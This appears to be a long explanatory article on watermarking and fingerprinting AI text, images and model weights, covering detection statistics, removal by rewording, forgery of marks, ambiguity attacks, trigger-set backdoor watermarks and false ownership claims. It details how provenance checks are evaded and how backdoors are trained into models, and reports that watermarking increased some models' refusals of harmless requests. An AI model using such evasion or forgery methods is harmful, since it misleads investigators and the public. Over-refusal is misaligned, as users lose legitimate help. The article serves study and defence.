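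Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and only "overcast" has a 1 in a one-round tournament. "Overcast" loses only if both entrants are "grey", so it wins three times in four. Under another key "grey" would have the advantage, and averaged over all keys each word still comes up half the time. The detector averages the 0s and 1s of the words in a text, and this average is about one half if the text is unmarked. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. A literal 30-round tournament would need a billion entrants, but software can calculate the final odds directly.

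In tests on small open models, with a 1% false positive rate, SynthID-Text detected more watermarked passages than Aaronson's method at the same length. Its advantage was greatest where the model had few plausible words to choose from. However, its use of the four preceding tokens makes it vulnerable to edits. If someone changes a quarter of the tokens at scattered positions, only about 24% of tokens remain intact along with the four before them. Detection should therefore drop steeply under light rewording, as it does for OpenAI's text watermark.

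The best-known evidence for SynthID-Text is about response quality. Google sent a random share of queries to a watermarked version of its Gemini chatbot and an equal number to an unmarked one, then compared user ratings over about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, both well within chance. In a smaller study, raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and had no significant preference. This is strong evidence that ordinary users don't notice the mark. The live test did not measure how well the mark survives editing, and thumbs-up ratings are a poor measure of accuracy.

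Google then introduced the mark across Gemini, and Anthropic adopted a version of it for Claude. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark now covers the company's current models and many older ones, but six of the older ones may not carry it reliably if a developer changes the randomness settings.

### Code and short factual answers

All these methods need several acceptable outputs to choose from, so they have little room to mark a book title, a standard loop in code or the answer to a sum.

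People disagree about how much this matters for code. Anthropic expects code generally to carry less of a watermark than prose, with much of the watermark in places such as comments. Aaronson thinks most code leaves plenty of room for one, since a programmer can name variables freely and write *a* + *b* or *b* + *a*. Both can be right, because a complete program contains thousands of such choices, while a one-line fix may contain none.

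Suppose the green-list example is changed so that only one token in five offers a real choice, and the software makes 70% of those tokens green. A passage of 200 tokens would then have an expected *z* of only 1.1. Reaching an expected *z* of 4 would take 2,500 tokens, compared with 100 if every token offered a choice.

Among the kinds of misuse that matter for safety, watermarks therefore work best on long persuasive writing, such as propaganda articles and fake testimonials, and badly on short phishing messages and technical answers. The dangerous part of a technical answer is often the few tokens that have to be right, such as a quantity or a command, and those carry no mark. The surrounding explanation may carry one, but the user doesn't need to keep it.

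The problem may grow as models improve, because there is less room for a watermark when fewer next words are likely. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to concentrate probability on fewer words, and that training on human feedback can narrow the choice further.

### Images and audio

An image has far more room for a hidden watermark than a paragraph of text. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Image adds the watermark after the model has generated the image, so one system can work with many different image generators. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks trained together. The encoder makes faint changes to an image, and the decoder learns to find them even after someone has cropped, compressed or recoloured it. By October 2025 Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames. OpenAI has since adopted SynthID for its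 images too, as Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026) notes.

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 common edits, including rotations, filters, noise, overlaid text and combinations of edits. One test applied each edit at a random strength, and the other at its maximum strength. They set the detection threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of unmarked images, averaged over the maximum-strength edits.

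| System | Detected, random strength | Detected, most severe strength | Detected, most severe combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.72% | 98.06% |
| Watermark Anything (Meta) | 90.62% | 83.37% | 55.96% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 (Meta) | about 89% | about 77% | about 31% |
| StegaStamp | about 72% | about 67% | about 27% |

SynthID-O's watermarks held up very well under everyday editing. They were also harder to see than its rivals' marks in a study where people looked for visible flaws. StegaStamp's watermarks withstood noise and compression very well but left the most visible traces.

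"Most severe" here means the far end of a range that the researchers chose in advance. The detection figures don't cover an attacker who studies the system and looks for its weak point. Gowal and colleagues deal with attackers separately. They consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult for people who have no access to the encoder or decoder. To do this, they tie each mark closely to its image, so that a mark taken from one image is hard to reuse on another. This addresses a weakness like the one in SDMI's marks, where measuring the change in one song was enough to undo it in another.

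Google can retrain the decoder when a new attack appears, but it can't recall images already in circulation. As with DVD encryption, any weakness in an old encoder stays in everything it marked.

A 0.1% false positive rate is high for a platform that checks everything. If one image in a thousand carries a mark, about half of the images SynthID-O flags would be unmarked. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure for text. A platform would need a stricter threshold or, as Gowal and colleagues recommend, a detector that gives no result in doubtful cases.

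SynthID-O's marks can also carry 136 bits. After the most severe combinations of edits, the decoder read about 89% of the bits correctly, which leaves around 14 wrong per image before any error correction. A damaged picture may therefore still show that it came from a marked system, but no longer show which one.

Audio offers much of the same freedom as pictures for hiding a mark, and a company can mark each part while the model is still generating the rest. Gowal and colleagues argue that their conclusions about deployment and attackers also apply to sound. But they measured only still images, so their 99.72% figure can't be applied to a cloned voice on a poor telephone line. Cinavia, the Blu-ray soundtrack mark, suggests that a mark in sound can survive recording by a microphone, but it could be repeated over a two-hour film, while a fraudulent voice message may last ten seconds.

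### Effects on truthfulness and refusals

Watermarking could undermine AI safety if it made models less truthful or more willing to help with harmful requests. Verma and colleagues tested several open models for these effects, using the green-list method and Aaronson's. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, watermarked models scored lower than unmarked ones, and the green-list method reduced scores more than Aaronson's.

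Watermarking made some models refuse more requests and others fewer. Refusals of harmless requests, such as how to "kill" a computer process, rose by 14.2% in Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini with the green list and by 43.5% with Aaronson's method. Alibaba's Qwen2-7B refused fewer harmless requests, but its unsafe answers rose by 1.2% and 3.9%, respectively. Llama and Mistral models hardly changed on harmless requests but gave more unsafe answers.

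The green-list result is easy to explain because the bonus changes the odds. Aaronson's method leaves the odds unchanged on average, so its large effect on Phi-3-Mini needs another explanation. Verma and colleagues think the method changes the model's answers by restricting the randomness available to it. The use of a single key could also contribute, because the odds stay the same only when averaged over many keys, and a deployed system may use one key for a long time. In a chat system, the hidden formatting just before an answer is often identical for every prompt. If the mark depends only on the last few tokens, the same random numbers then determine the first word of every answer, and that word often determines whether the answer is a refusal. One key might therefore make refusals more likely for all prompts, while another makes them less likely. Repeating the experiment with many keys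 would test this explanation.

The same question applies to SynthID-Text, which Verma and colleagues did not test. Its usual setting preserves the model's probabilities for any single response, but Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that it makes separate responses less varied. They found no significant change on standard ability tests, and Anthropic reports no effect on content, creativity or readability in internal testing. Neither result covers refusals of dangerous requests, which are too rare in ordinary traffic to affect average ratings. A company could easily check this by running its existing safety tests with the watermark on, using several different keys.

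Verma and colleagues also propose a remedy in which the system writes two to four marked answers and a separate model, trained to judge quality and safety, picks the best. This largely restored truthfulness and refusals without weakening detection, though it multiplies the computation needed for each answer. To get different answers to choose from, they had to add some randomness to Aaronson's method, so it loses its exact guarantee about the odds.

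### Ordinary editing and deliberate removal

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguish weak watermarks, which survive a specified set of changes, from strong ones, which no attacker with limited computing power can remove without clearly lowering quality. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge how well an output answers the prompt. The second is that the attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality and that, when repeated, can turn one good output into a wide range of others.

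The argument depends on marked outputs being rare. A prompt such as "write an essay on the causes of the First World War" has a huge number of good answers. A detector with a low false positive rate must classify nearly all of them as unmarked, because a person might have written any of them. An attacker who can move freely among the good answers will therefore almost certainly reach an unmarked one. The result holds for any watermark that fits the assumptions, even if the attacker does not know the key or the method.

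Zhang and colleagues tested this on text from Llama 2 with three published watermarks. Average *z* scores fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green list, and from 8.2 to 1.5 and 3.5 to 0.7 for the other two. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the originals only slightly higher, by an average of less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. That average excludes failed removals, so it doesn't measure the quality of the text they produced. The researchers report similar success against two image watermarks. The experiments used much weaker models than today's, which probably made the watermarks harder to remove, because a better model is also better at assessing quality.

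Either assumption can fail. A person who asks for a difficult technical design may be unable to tell whether an altered version still works. Code that must be exact may have few good variants that an attacker can move between, although such code would carry only a weak watermark. Both assumptions seem sound for persuasive writing. Aaronson accepts that a little extra work can remove watermarks like those in Claude and Gemini. He sees some promise in newer schemes that mark the meaning of a text instead of its words, but these come with no guarantee. Ceppi and Sanchez also cite studies in which attackers who adapted to a watermark reduced its detection rate.

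The theorem also highlights a difference between piracy and misuse. A pirate wants a particular film, so any change that spoils the film defeats the purpose. A student or propagandist will accept a different text if it earns the same grade or persuades as well. Copyright marks benefited from the copier's need for the original, an advantage that marks on AI text mostly lack. Images fall in between, because a forger needs a picture of a certain politician in a certain situation but can use any convincing version.

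Anthropic says that light editing probably leaves its watermark in place and a complete rewrite removes it, but that text rewritten so thoroughly is arguably no longer AI-generated. That is a reasonable answer for deciding who wrote an essay, but it doesn't help with a fraudulent letter, which does the same harm after it is reworded.

A watermark that survives ordinary editing is therefore enough to label the output of people who aren't trying to hide it, and probably to catch careless wrongdoers, but it won't stop a determined person from removing it from a single text, especially a short one. Zhang and colleagues think weak watermarks are still useful for filtering training data and making misinformation harder to produce.

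An operation that publishes in bulk is easier to detect. Suppose an influence campaign rewords its posts until each 50-token post keeps only a quarter of the signal in the green-list example. A single post would have an expected *z* of 0.7, too weak to identify it as watermarked, but a hundred posts together would have a *z* of about 7. CATER was meant to catch imitators in this way, by adding up faint evidence over many outputs. This approach may suit investigations of coordinated campaigns better than a verdict on each post. The investigator has to know from other evidence which posts belong together, and has to discount repeated slogans, since a hundred copies of one phrase are only one piece of evidence.

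## Forged marks and rival claims

An attacker who can't remove a mark may still gain by adding one, or by claiming that one was there all along. The detector then works as designed, but people draw the wrong conclusion from the result.

### Two originals of one picture

Scott Craver, who later helped break the SDMI marks, and three colleagues raised the problem in *Can invisible watermarks resolve rightful ownerships?* (1997). Their method is called the *ambiguity attack*, and Ratakonda, Dugad and Ahuja explain it step by step in *Digital Image Watermarking*.

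Suppose Alice takes a photograph *O*, adds her mark *a* and publishes *A* = *O* + *a*. She keeps *O* to herself. Bob invents a mark *b*, subtracts it from the published picture, and presents the result, *F* = *A* − *b*, as the original that he took. An expert now tests for each mark as Cox and colleagues proposed, by subtracting the claimant's original from a picture and comparing what remains with the claimant's mark. If each mark is a list of 1,000 random numbers and a score above 5 counts as a match, the expected scores are:

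| Picture tested | Original subtracted | What remains | Whose mark matches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A*, the published picture | *O* | *a* | Alice's | 32 |
| *A*, the published picture | *F* | *b* | Bob's | 32 |
| *F*, Bob's "original" | *O* | *a* − *b* | Alice's | 22 |
| *O*, Alice's original | *F* | *b* − *a* | Bob's | 22 |

Bob's mark turns up even in Alice's private original, which he has never seen. Making the marks more robust doesn't help Alice, because *O* looks like a slightly edited copy of *A*, and a robust mark is supposed to survive such edits. The low false positive rate doesn't help either, because it holds only if Bob's original is unrelated to his mark, and he made one from the other.

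*Resolving rightful ownerships with invisible watermarking techniques* (Craver, Memon and colleagues, 1998) proposed marks that are hard to work backwards from. In two of the designs, the owner computes the mark from the original with a hash, a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. Bob can no longer choose his mark first and build an original around it, because any change to the original changes the mark.

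Adelsbach, Katzenbeisser and Veith point out in *Watermarking Schemes Provably Secure Against Copy and Ambiguity Attacks* (2003) that he can still guess, by making up an original, computing its mark and checking whether the detector finds it in *A*. If one unrelated mark in 3.5 million passes, he needs about 3.5 million guesses, which a computer can make without much work. A threshold of 10 would raise that to about 10²³ guesses, but the detector would miss more damaged marks. Other researchers, however, broke both designs with less work than guessing. A proof that needs no outside party is possible in principle. According to *Achieving non-ambiguity of quantization based watermarking* (2006), one scheme with such a proof requires a mark more than three billion numbers long, about 85 times as many as there are colour values in a 12-megapixel photograph.

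An outside party can establish who came first, which the marks can't. If, before publishing, Alice deposits *O* and *a* with a registrar or has a hash of them timestamped, Bob's date will be later, since he can't build *F* until he has seen *A*. Adelsbach and colleagues go further by having a trusted party sign the original, the owner's name and the key, and making the signature part of the mark. They prove that an attacker who has no dealings with the trusted party could produce a rival mark only by forging a signature.

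But Bob may be a customer of the trusted party too. He could submit one invented original after another until a signed mark happens to match. Adelsbach and colleagues suggest that the trusted party keep a database and refuse to sign anything that resembles an earlier deposit. Settling the dispute then depends mostly on the database, which records only who registered first, so Bob can still register a picture by someone who never registers anything.

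### Moving a mark to another picture

The *copy attack* puts a genuine mark on content that the mark's issuer never marked. In *Watermark copy attack*, Kutter, Voloshynovskyy and Herrigel (2000) treated the mark as noise and estimated it by filtering a marked picture. They then adapted the estimate to a second picture and added it there. The attack requires neither the key nor any knowledge of the watermarking method, and it worked very well on commercial and non-commercial schemes. The SDMI team used much the same kind of estimate to erase a mark.

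The estimate can be rough. If its correlation with the true mark is only 0.3, it still scores about 0.3 × 32, or 9.5, in Cox and colleagues' method.

Voloshynovskiy, Pereira and colleagues (2001), in *Attacks on Digital Watermarks*, explain that copying mainly works on marks that the embedder simply adds to the picture. Other schemes write a bit by rounding a pixel's brightness, for example to an even value for 0 or an odd value for 1. Raising a pixel from 102 to 103 then writes a 1, but copying that "+1" to a pixel of 57 gives 58, which reads as a 0. A mark that depends on the picture in this way is much harder to copy to another picture.

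### Forged marks on AI text

The ambiguity attack is less of a threat to AI companies. Anyone who checks for a company's mark uses a key that the company fixed in advance, so an attacker can't substitute another. Rival claims over models are different because the claimant may supply the test. Copying the mark is a bigger problem for AI companies, because anyone can get marked text from a chatbot.

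One way to forge a watermark is to learn its pattern from samples of marked text. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier attacks of this kind took a million queries or millions of marked tokens. *RLSpoofer* (2026) presents an attack that needs far fewer samples and no access to the detector. In *DITTO* (2025), the forger trains a second model on the marked model's output. The second model picks up the watermark along with the style, so detectors attribute its text to the wrong company. The forger can also strengthen the signal without noticeably worsening the text.

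Designers can make the pattern harder to learn by letting each word's mark depend on more of the preceding words. When it depends on only one, common pairs such as "of the" appear so often that a forger soon learns which words the key favours after "of". Using four preceding words makes most combinations rare, but each edit then disrupts five positions instead of two. *PASA* (2026) cites work that identified this trade-off between resisting forgery and resisting removal.

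An easier method is to ask the model for a harmless text and edit it, which doesn't require learning anything about the watermark. Pang and colleagues took a marked passage about Alan Turing, moved his birth from 1912 to 1950 and made him American, and the *z* score stayed at 5.98. They then had GPT-4 change fewer than three words in marked passages from Llama 2 to make them inaccurate or reverse their meaning. With the green-list watermark, 94.17% of the results still scored above the threshold of 4. They checked 100 by hand and found that 92 were fluent and either false or opposite in meaning. In another test, they inserted offensive words at random and could typically add more than 20 for every 100 words in the original before the detector stopped reporting a mark.

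The earlier green-list example shows why this is easy. A 200-token passage with 140 green tokens scores 5.7. Replacing three tokens can turn at most six green positions red, which would lower the score only to 4.8.

Tuning the detector can't remove this conflict between robustness and resistance to forgery. Inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, but it is as small an edit as correcting a typo. A detector that still finds the mark after the correction will usually still find it after the "not" is inserted. If it finds the mark in neither case, anyone can remove the mark by correcting typos.

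Some researchers therefore try to measure changes in meaning instead of wording. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes a defence that trains a model to react to edits that distort the meaning and ignore those that preserve it. This improves the trade-off, but the mark is only as reliable as that model. The model may treat a wrong birth year as a small change, and a forger needs to find only one damaging edit that it misses.

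### Forged marks on images

Many image generators start from a block of random numbers and turn it step by step into a picture. Some watermarks hide a coded message in the plus and minus signs of those numbers. *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested two such watermarks. Both come with proofs that nobody without the key can tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. The proofs don't prevent forgery, because a forger can copy a mark without being able to detect it.

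The forger needs one marked picture and a public image model. Running the model backwards on the picture approximately recovers its starting numbers, which carry the mark. The forger can then generate a new picture from those numbers with a different prompt, or slightly alter a real photograph until running the model backwards on it gives those numbers. When the forger used the same model as the company, the detectors accepted at least 92% of the new pictures and nearly all the altered photographs.

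Marks that software adds to finished images can also be forged. Elsahar, Lacatusu and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, forged several kinds of mark, each from a single marked image, without knowing how the marking worked. SynthID-Image ties each mark to its image, which should make forgery harder.

A claim like Bob's is also possible with images. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) reports that adding a new watermark can erase or mask an older one, so whoever marks a picture last can plausibly claim to have made it. Alice was better off in 1997 because her own mark survived.

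### A second claimant or a discredited witness

Forgery in an ownership dispute creates a second claimant. Bob has to come forward under his own name, produce his supposed original and answer questions about where he took it. Alice can reply with her other frames from the same afternoon, and the court can take months to decide.

A forger who targets a safety use can stay anonymous and needs only to create doubt. If someone copies an AI company's mark onto a genuine photograph of a massacre, anyone who checks the photograph will get the false result that it is AI-generated. This harms the photographer and the victims, who may have no relationship with the company and no access to its detector. If the forger instead marks a fabricated picture, investigators may blame a company whose model didn't produce it and fail to examine the real source. In either case, a correction is of little use if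 it arrives after an election.

Forgery also weakens genuine marks. *Safeguarding Digital Library Contents and Users*, a 1997 paper by IBM researchers, warned that if watermarks can be forged, anyone incriminated by one can call it a forgery. A company whose model produced a harmful picture could claim that the watermark was forged, just as an innocent company could.

### Remedies that bind the mark to the content

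Pang and colleagues suggest adding a digital signature to a model's output. A forger couldn't produce one, but it can verify only verbatim text. The IBM researchers had already described a way to keep some robustness by putting two marks in an image. The robust mark indicates that the user should check for the fragile one, which breaks if anyone alters the image. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) does the same for text, mixing both signals into every token.

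This old remedy works well here too, provided people interpret the result correctly. If only the robust mark remains, the text probably began with the company's model and somebody has since changed it. Nobody can then reliably attribute a particular sentence to the company, but the marks don't show whether the change was a corrected comma or an added slander. Many users edit what they get, so broken fragile marks will be common and will usually result from harmless edits.

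Another remedy makes the mark depend on what the picture shows. *MetaSeal* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2025) embeds a content-dependent cryptographic mark, so that a mark copied to another picture fails verification and malicious alterations become visible. Wang and colleagues' system, Tripwire-WM, stores a 128-bit summary of the content in the sizes of the starting numbers, because the two existing marks don't use those sizes. A forged picture then carries the summary of the picture its mark was copied from, and the detector reports the mismatch. The table gives the results when the forger has the company's own model. SemBind, an earlier defence, also ties the mark to the content.

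| Defence | Genuine images accepted | New pictures with a copied mark accepted | Altered photographs with a copied mark accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7–100% | 92.2–96.9% | 99–100% |
| SemBind | 99.5–100% | 16.9–61.4% | 9–55% |
| Tripwire-WM | 99.0–99.6% | 1.4–13.4% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues argue that a detector should report forgeries as well as reject them, because a company that sees only the result "unmarked" never learns that someone is attacking it. In these tests, Tripwire-WM flagged 78–94% of the new pictures and all the altered photographs, and could identify the image the forger had used. It wrongly flagged at most 1% of genuine images after ordinary edits such as blurring and compression.

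These results are strong, but the defence has drawbacks. The summary has to describe a picture that doesn't exist yet, so the software first generates a draft, which about doubles the generation time. The forger must also be unable to query the detector, which a public checking page would let them do. The defence is weakest when the forgery resembles its source. On the harder set of prompts, it accepted about a quarter of the forgeries whose prompts were closest to the original's. A forger who keeps a marked crowd scene and changes only the slogan on a banner might succeed for the same reason as one who adds "not" to a paragraph.

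### Remedies that need a registry

*From Weak to Strong Watermarking*, by Hopper, Molnar and Wagner, defines the ideal watermark as a list of marked works. The issuer marks a work by adding it to the list, and the detector tests a work by looking for anything similar on the list. Copying a mark onto other content achieves nothing, because that content doesn't resemble anything on the list. The paper shows how to approach this ideal without a live connection between marking and detection, using encryption, a mark that resists removal, and the signature of a trusted party who takes part only in the marking.

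An AI company could fill that role for its own output, since it is present whenever its model produces something. But the rule against registering near-duplicates doesn't carry over. It protects Alice because few people would independently take the same photograph, whereas thousands of customers may ask an image generator for much the same sunset.

Timestamps don't work well in the most serious case either. Suppose a photographer publishes a genuine picture of a minister taking a bribe. The minister's ally copies an AI mark onto it and claims that the photographer published an AI image after stripping its mark. This is Bob's argument again, and both sides present their version as the original. An early timestamp proves only that the photographer had the picture by that date, and someone could have generated and stripped an AI image before then. Other frames or a signed record from the camera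 would be better evidence.

The AI company could refute the ally's story if it had a complete, searchable record of its model's output. The search would have to match edited copies to their originals, and the record would raise privacy problems because it would include every customer's private pictures. The record would also cover only that company's output. No registry covers all AI output, and nobody keeps one for the models that people run on their own computers.

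## Watermarks and fingerprints in model weights

Even without a registry of what people generate, a developer can try to identify the model that produced a given output. The first people to mark models wanted to protect an investment, because training was slow and expensive and anyone who bought a model could copy it.

### A bit string in the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, expected companies to sell trained models through something like an app store and wanted to protect the sellers' rights. The obvious method, adjusting a trained model's weights until they encode a message, worked badly. On a small image classifier, an adjustment strong enough to write every bit correctly raised the error rate from 8.0% to 10.6%.

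They therefore wrote the message during training. The owner picks one layer of the network, condenses it into a list of numbers *w*, and draws a secret table *X* of random numbers with one row for each bit. To read bit *j*, the owner multiplies the list by row *j*, term by term, and adds up the results:

*b*ⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ *X*ⱼᵢ*w*ᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce a cost *E*₀, which measures the network's mistakes. Uchida and colleagues added a second cost, *E*ᵣ, which is high when the sums have the wrong signs for the owner's message:

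*E* = *E*₀ + λ*E*ᵣ

A large network has many sets of weights that work about equally well, and an extra term in the loss function steers training towards one that also encodes the watermark. With that term's coefficient, λ, set to 0.01, a network carrying a 256-bit watermark misclassified 7.97% of test images, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked network.

In a dispute, the owner produces the table and the message and reads the bits from the suspect's weights. An unmarked network would match each bit with probability one half. The mark had no errors after *fine-tuning* (training a finished model further, usually for a new task). It also had none after the researchers set the smallest 65% of the layer's weights to zero, and only two errors at 80%. Writing a second mark over the first flipped more bits, up to 31%. Even then, about 177 of the 256 would match, and a match that good happens by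 chance about once in two billion tries.

That figure holds only if the owner drew the table before seeing the suspect network. Someone who draws it afterwards can find a table that extracts any message from any network, which is the ambiguity attack again, so the owner needs a timestamp for the table. The examiner also needs the suspect's weights, and a thief who runs the model on a private server won't hand them over.

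### Trigger inputs with preset answers

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, used a *backdoor* as a mark that an owner can check by querying the model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only on certain inputs. They gave each of 100 abstract pictures a random label, such as "automobile", and mixed two of the pictures into every batch of training images.

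The marked network learned the preset answers for all 100 pictures and still classified 93.8% of ordinary test images correctly, about the same as an unmarked network. The unmarked network gave the preset answer for 7 of the 100 pictures, close to the 10 expected by chance with ten possible labels.

Before releasing the model, the owner publishes a timestamped *commitment* to the pictures and labels, a cryptographic record that keeps them secret but prevents later changes. In a dispute, a judge opens the commitment, confirms that the labels are wrong, and runs the pictures through the suspect model. If the judge requires 50 matches out of 100, a network that labels the pictures at random would pass about once in 10²³ tries.

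The mark survived four kinds of fine-tuning almost intact if the owner had included the trigger pictures from the start of training, but it was much weaker if they were added to a finished network.

Verifying the mark can expose it to removal, because anyone who sees the pictures can train the model to answer them normally. Adi and colleagues think this is acceptable for intellectual property, where a judge can keep the pictures secret. They also sketch a protocol that lets an owner prove repeatedly that the mark is there without revealing it. Safety uses would need such a protocol more than courts do, since several platforms and agencies might want to check the same model.

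### Fingerprints with nothing added

*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses "fingerprinting" for both inserted marks and traits that a model already has, which may be in its weights, its internal activity or its answers to chosen questions. These existing traits can identify models whose developers never marked them.

The best evidence comes from *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether two models began training from separate random weights. A layer of a language model contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order, which is why Fernandez could mark copies of a model by reordering their weights without changing what the copies compute. Two models trained separately would therefore have similar units in the same positions only by chance, whereas a fine-tuned copy inherits its parent's order.

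The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It then measures how well the two orders agree. If *d* is the difference in position within a pair and *h* is the number of units, the rank correlation is

*r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*h*(*h*² − 1))

For unrelated models, the correlation *r* is close to zero. With 10,000 units, its standard deviation is about 0.01, so even a correlation of 0.1 would be ten standard deviations from zero. The false positive rate follows from the symmetry of training and doesn't depend on the data either developer used.

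Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the architecture of Meta's Llama 2, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models was a version of Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

A thief can defeat this test by shuffling the units after copying the model. (Another shuffle would presumably also scramble Fernandez's per-customer marks.) Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that realigns the units before comparing them. This test gives no exact error rate, but its scores on 141 pairs of unrelated models looked like chance. It still recognised copies in which the researchers had retrained whole layers from scratch. It also works between models of different sizes, and identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had used as the starting point for the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

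Both tests need the weights of both models. They also treat a model that merely learned from another's outputs as independent.

### False claims over models

Adi and colleagues proved that a cheat could not prepare a winning set of trigger pictures in advance. The proof assumes, among other things, that models label meaningless pictures at random and that a model which rarely errs on ordinary pictures will also rarely err on the ones a cheat selects.

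Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, showed that the second assumption can fail. They used *adversarial examples*, pictures changed slightly to make a classifier err, which often fool other classifiers trained on a similar task. A dishonest accuser trains a classifier, along with a few others to test on, and alters 100 pictures until they fool the whole group. The accuser then timestamps the pictures as a trigger set. When a competitor later releases an independent model, it makes many of the same mistakes on those pictures. The accuser claims it is a stolen copy and can cite the genuine timestamp as evidence.

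The outcome depends on how many matches the judge requires. Liu and colleagues considered a strict threshold, set at the lowest score among known copies, and a compromise between the scores of copies and those of innocent models. They tested six schemes, including that of Adi and colleagues, for which the results were:

| Innocent model | Preset answers it gave | Compromise threshold | Strict threshold |
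|---|---|---|---|
| Small object classifier, different design and training data | 94.3% | 29.0% | 48.0% |
| Amazon's Rekognition face-analysis service | 68.4% | 42.4% | 59.0% |

False claims succeeded against all six schemes at the compromise threshold. At the strict threshold, a single scheme resisted them on two of the three image collections, and only because it required every answer to match. A real thief could evade that requirement by changing one answer. Once the practice models were trained, preparing the false evidence took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

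Fingerprints have the same weakness. One of the six schemes was a fingerprint based on adversarial examples, and *FIT-Print* (2025) reports successful false claims against three fingerprinting methods that compare models' answers to test samples. As a defence, it proposes fingerprints aimed at a chosen target.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several unrelated models and reject any trigger set that also produces matches on them. This seems the most practical remedy, but an accuser could study the judge's models, so the judge would have to limit claims or charge for them. The accused developer can also train its model to resist adversarial examples. In one test, this cut the match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, still slightly above the 29% threshold, and lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by about three points.

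All these experiments used image classifiers. A language model's preset answer might be an odd phrase that no unrelated model would produce by accident, which makes this attack harder. A false claimant could still register a question that leads almost any model to the same phrase, so testing unrelated models remains worthwhile.

The weight comparison of Zhu and colleagues is less vulnerable to false claims. A cheat could reorder the units of an unrelated model to line up with the suspect's, but only after seeing the suspect's weights. Developers can prevent this by each timestamping a hash of their weights before release. The timestamps also help show who copied whom, which can't be determined from the comparison alone.

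These differences matter more if authorities act on the result. A company that wins a false ownership claim may collect damages, but if regulators shut down suspected copies of a dangerous model, a false claim could force an innocent competitor offline.

### A watermark that is also a backdoor

Safety auditors look for hidden triggers because someone may have trained a model to behave well until its input contains a certain phrase or picture. Adi and colleagues build their watermark from the same kind of trigger. Because "a user may suspect that a model is backdoored", they strengthen their definition of a backdoor to require that such a user be unable to remove it.

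A trigger watermark is safe only while auditors lack a tool that reliably finds hidden triggers, because a thief could use the same tool to find the owner's mark and train it away. Without such a tool, a malicious backdoor built the same way is as safe as the mark. Research on watermark removal and backdoor defence already overlaps. *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (2020) cites earlier work on both.

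The watermark itself is usually harmless, since labelling an abstract picture as an automobile hurts nobody. But an auditor who finds one unexplained trigger can't tell whether it is the developer's mark or a sign of something worse. A cautious company might also retrain a downloaded model to remove possible backdoors and unknowingly erase the mark. If the company's copy later leaked, the developer would not recognise it.

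A cooperative developer can reduce the conflict by showing the trigger set in confidence to the auditor, who can then treat every other trigger as suspicious. This requires trusting the auditor with a secret that could be used to destroy the watermark. It also doesn't help someone who downloads a model of uncertain origin and has no developer to ask. The commitment only partly protects against a developer who passes off a malicious trigger as a watermark, because it proves that the developer planned the behaviour but not that the behaviour is harmless.

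Marks can also interfere with other protections a developer wants to keep. Szyller and Asokan (2022) trained more than 1,000 small image classifiers to measure this in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*. They combined a trigger watermark with *differentially private training*, which limits how much a model can learn from any single example to protect the privacy of people in the data. They also combined it with *adversarial training*, which trains a model to withstand images altered to cause errors.

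| Images | Preset answers given, watermark alone | Preset answers given, with private training | Altered pictures classified correctly, adversarial training alone | Altered pictures classified correctly, with watermark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97% | 36% | 95% | 88% |
| Clothing | 99% | 30% | 69% | 51% |
| Animals and vehicles | 97% | 12% | 82% | 65% |

Private training destroyed the watermark because a trigger set works only if the model memorises a few strange examples, which private training is designed to prevent. The private model for animals and vehicles was only 38% accurate even without a watermark. But poor training can't be the whole explanation, because the digit classifier also lost most of its watermark while still getting 97% of ordinary images right.

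The watermark survived when combined with adversarial training, but the model became easier to fool. This is the clearest case of an ownership mark weakening a safety property. Szyller and Asokan suspect that the randomly labelled pictures make it easier for an attacker to find a small change that causes a wrong answer.

Exempting the trigger pictures from private training fully restored the watermarks for digits and clothing and raised the one for animals and vehicles to 67%, though it is debatable whether a model trained this way still counts as private. Exempting them from adversarial training made little difference.

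Dataset inference, a fingerprint that tests whether a suspect model was trained on the owner's data, conflicted with neither protection. However, it sometimes wrongly flagged models that had been trained only on similar data. Szyller and Asokan warn against using it unless the owner's data is unique.

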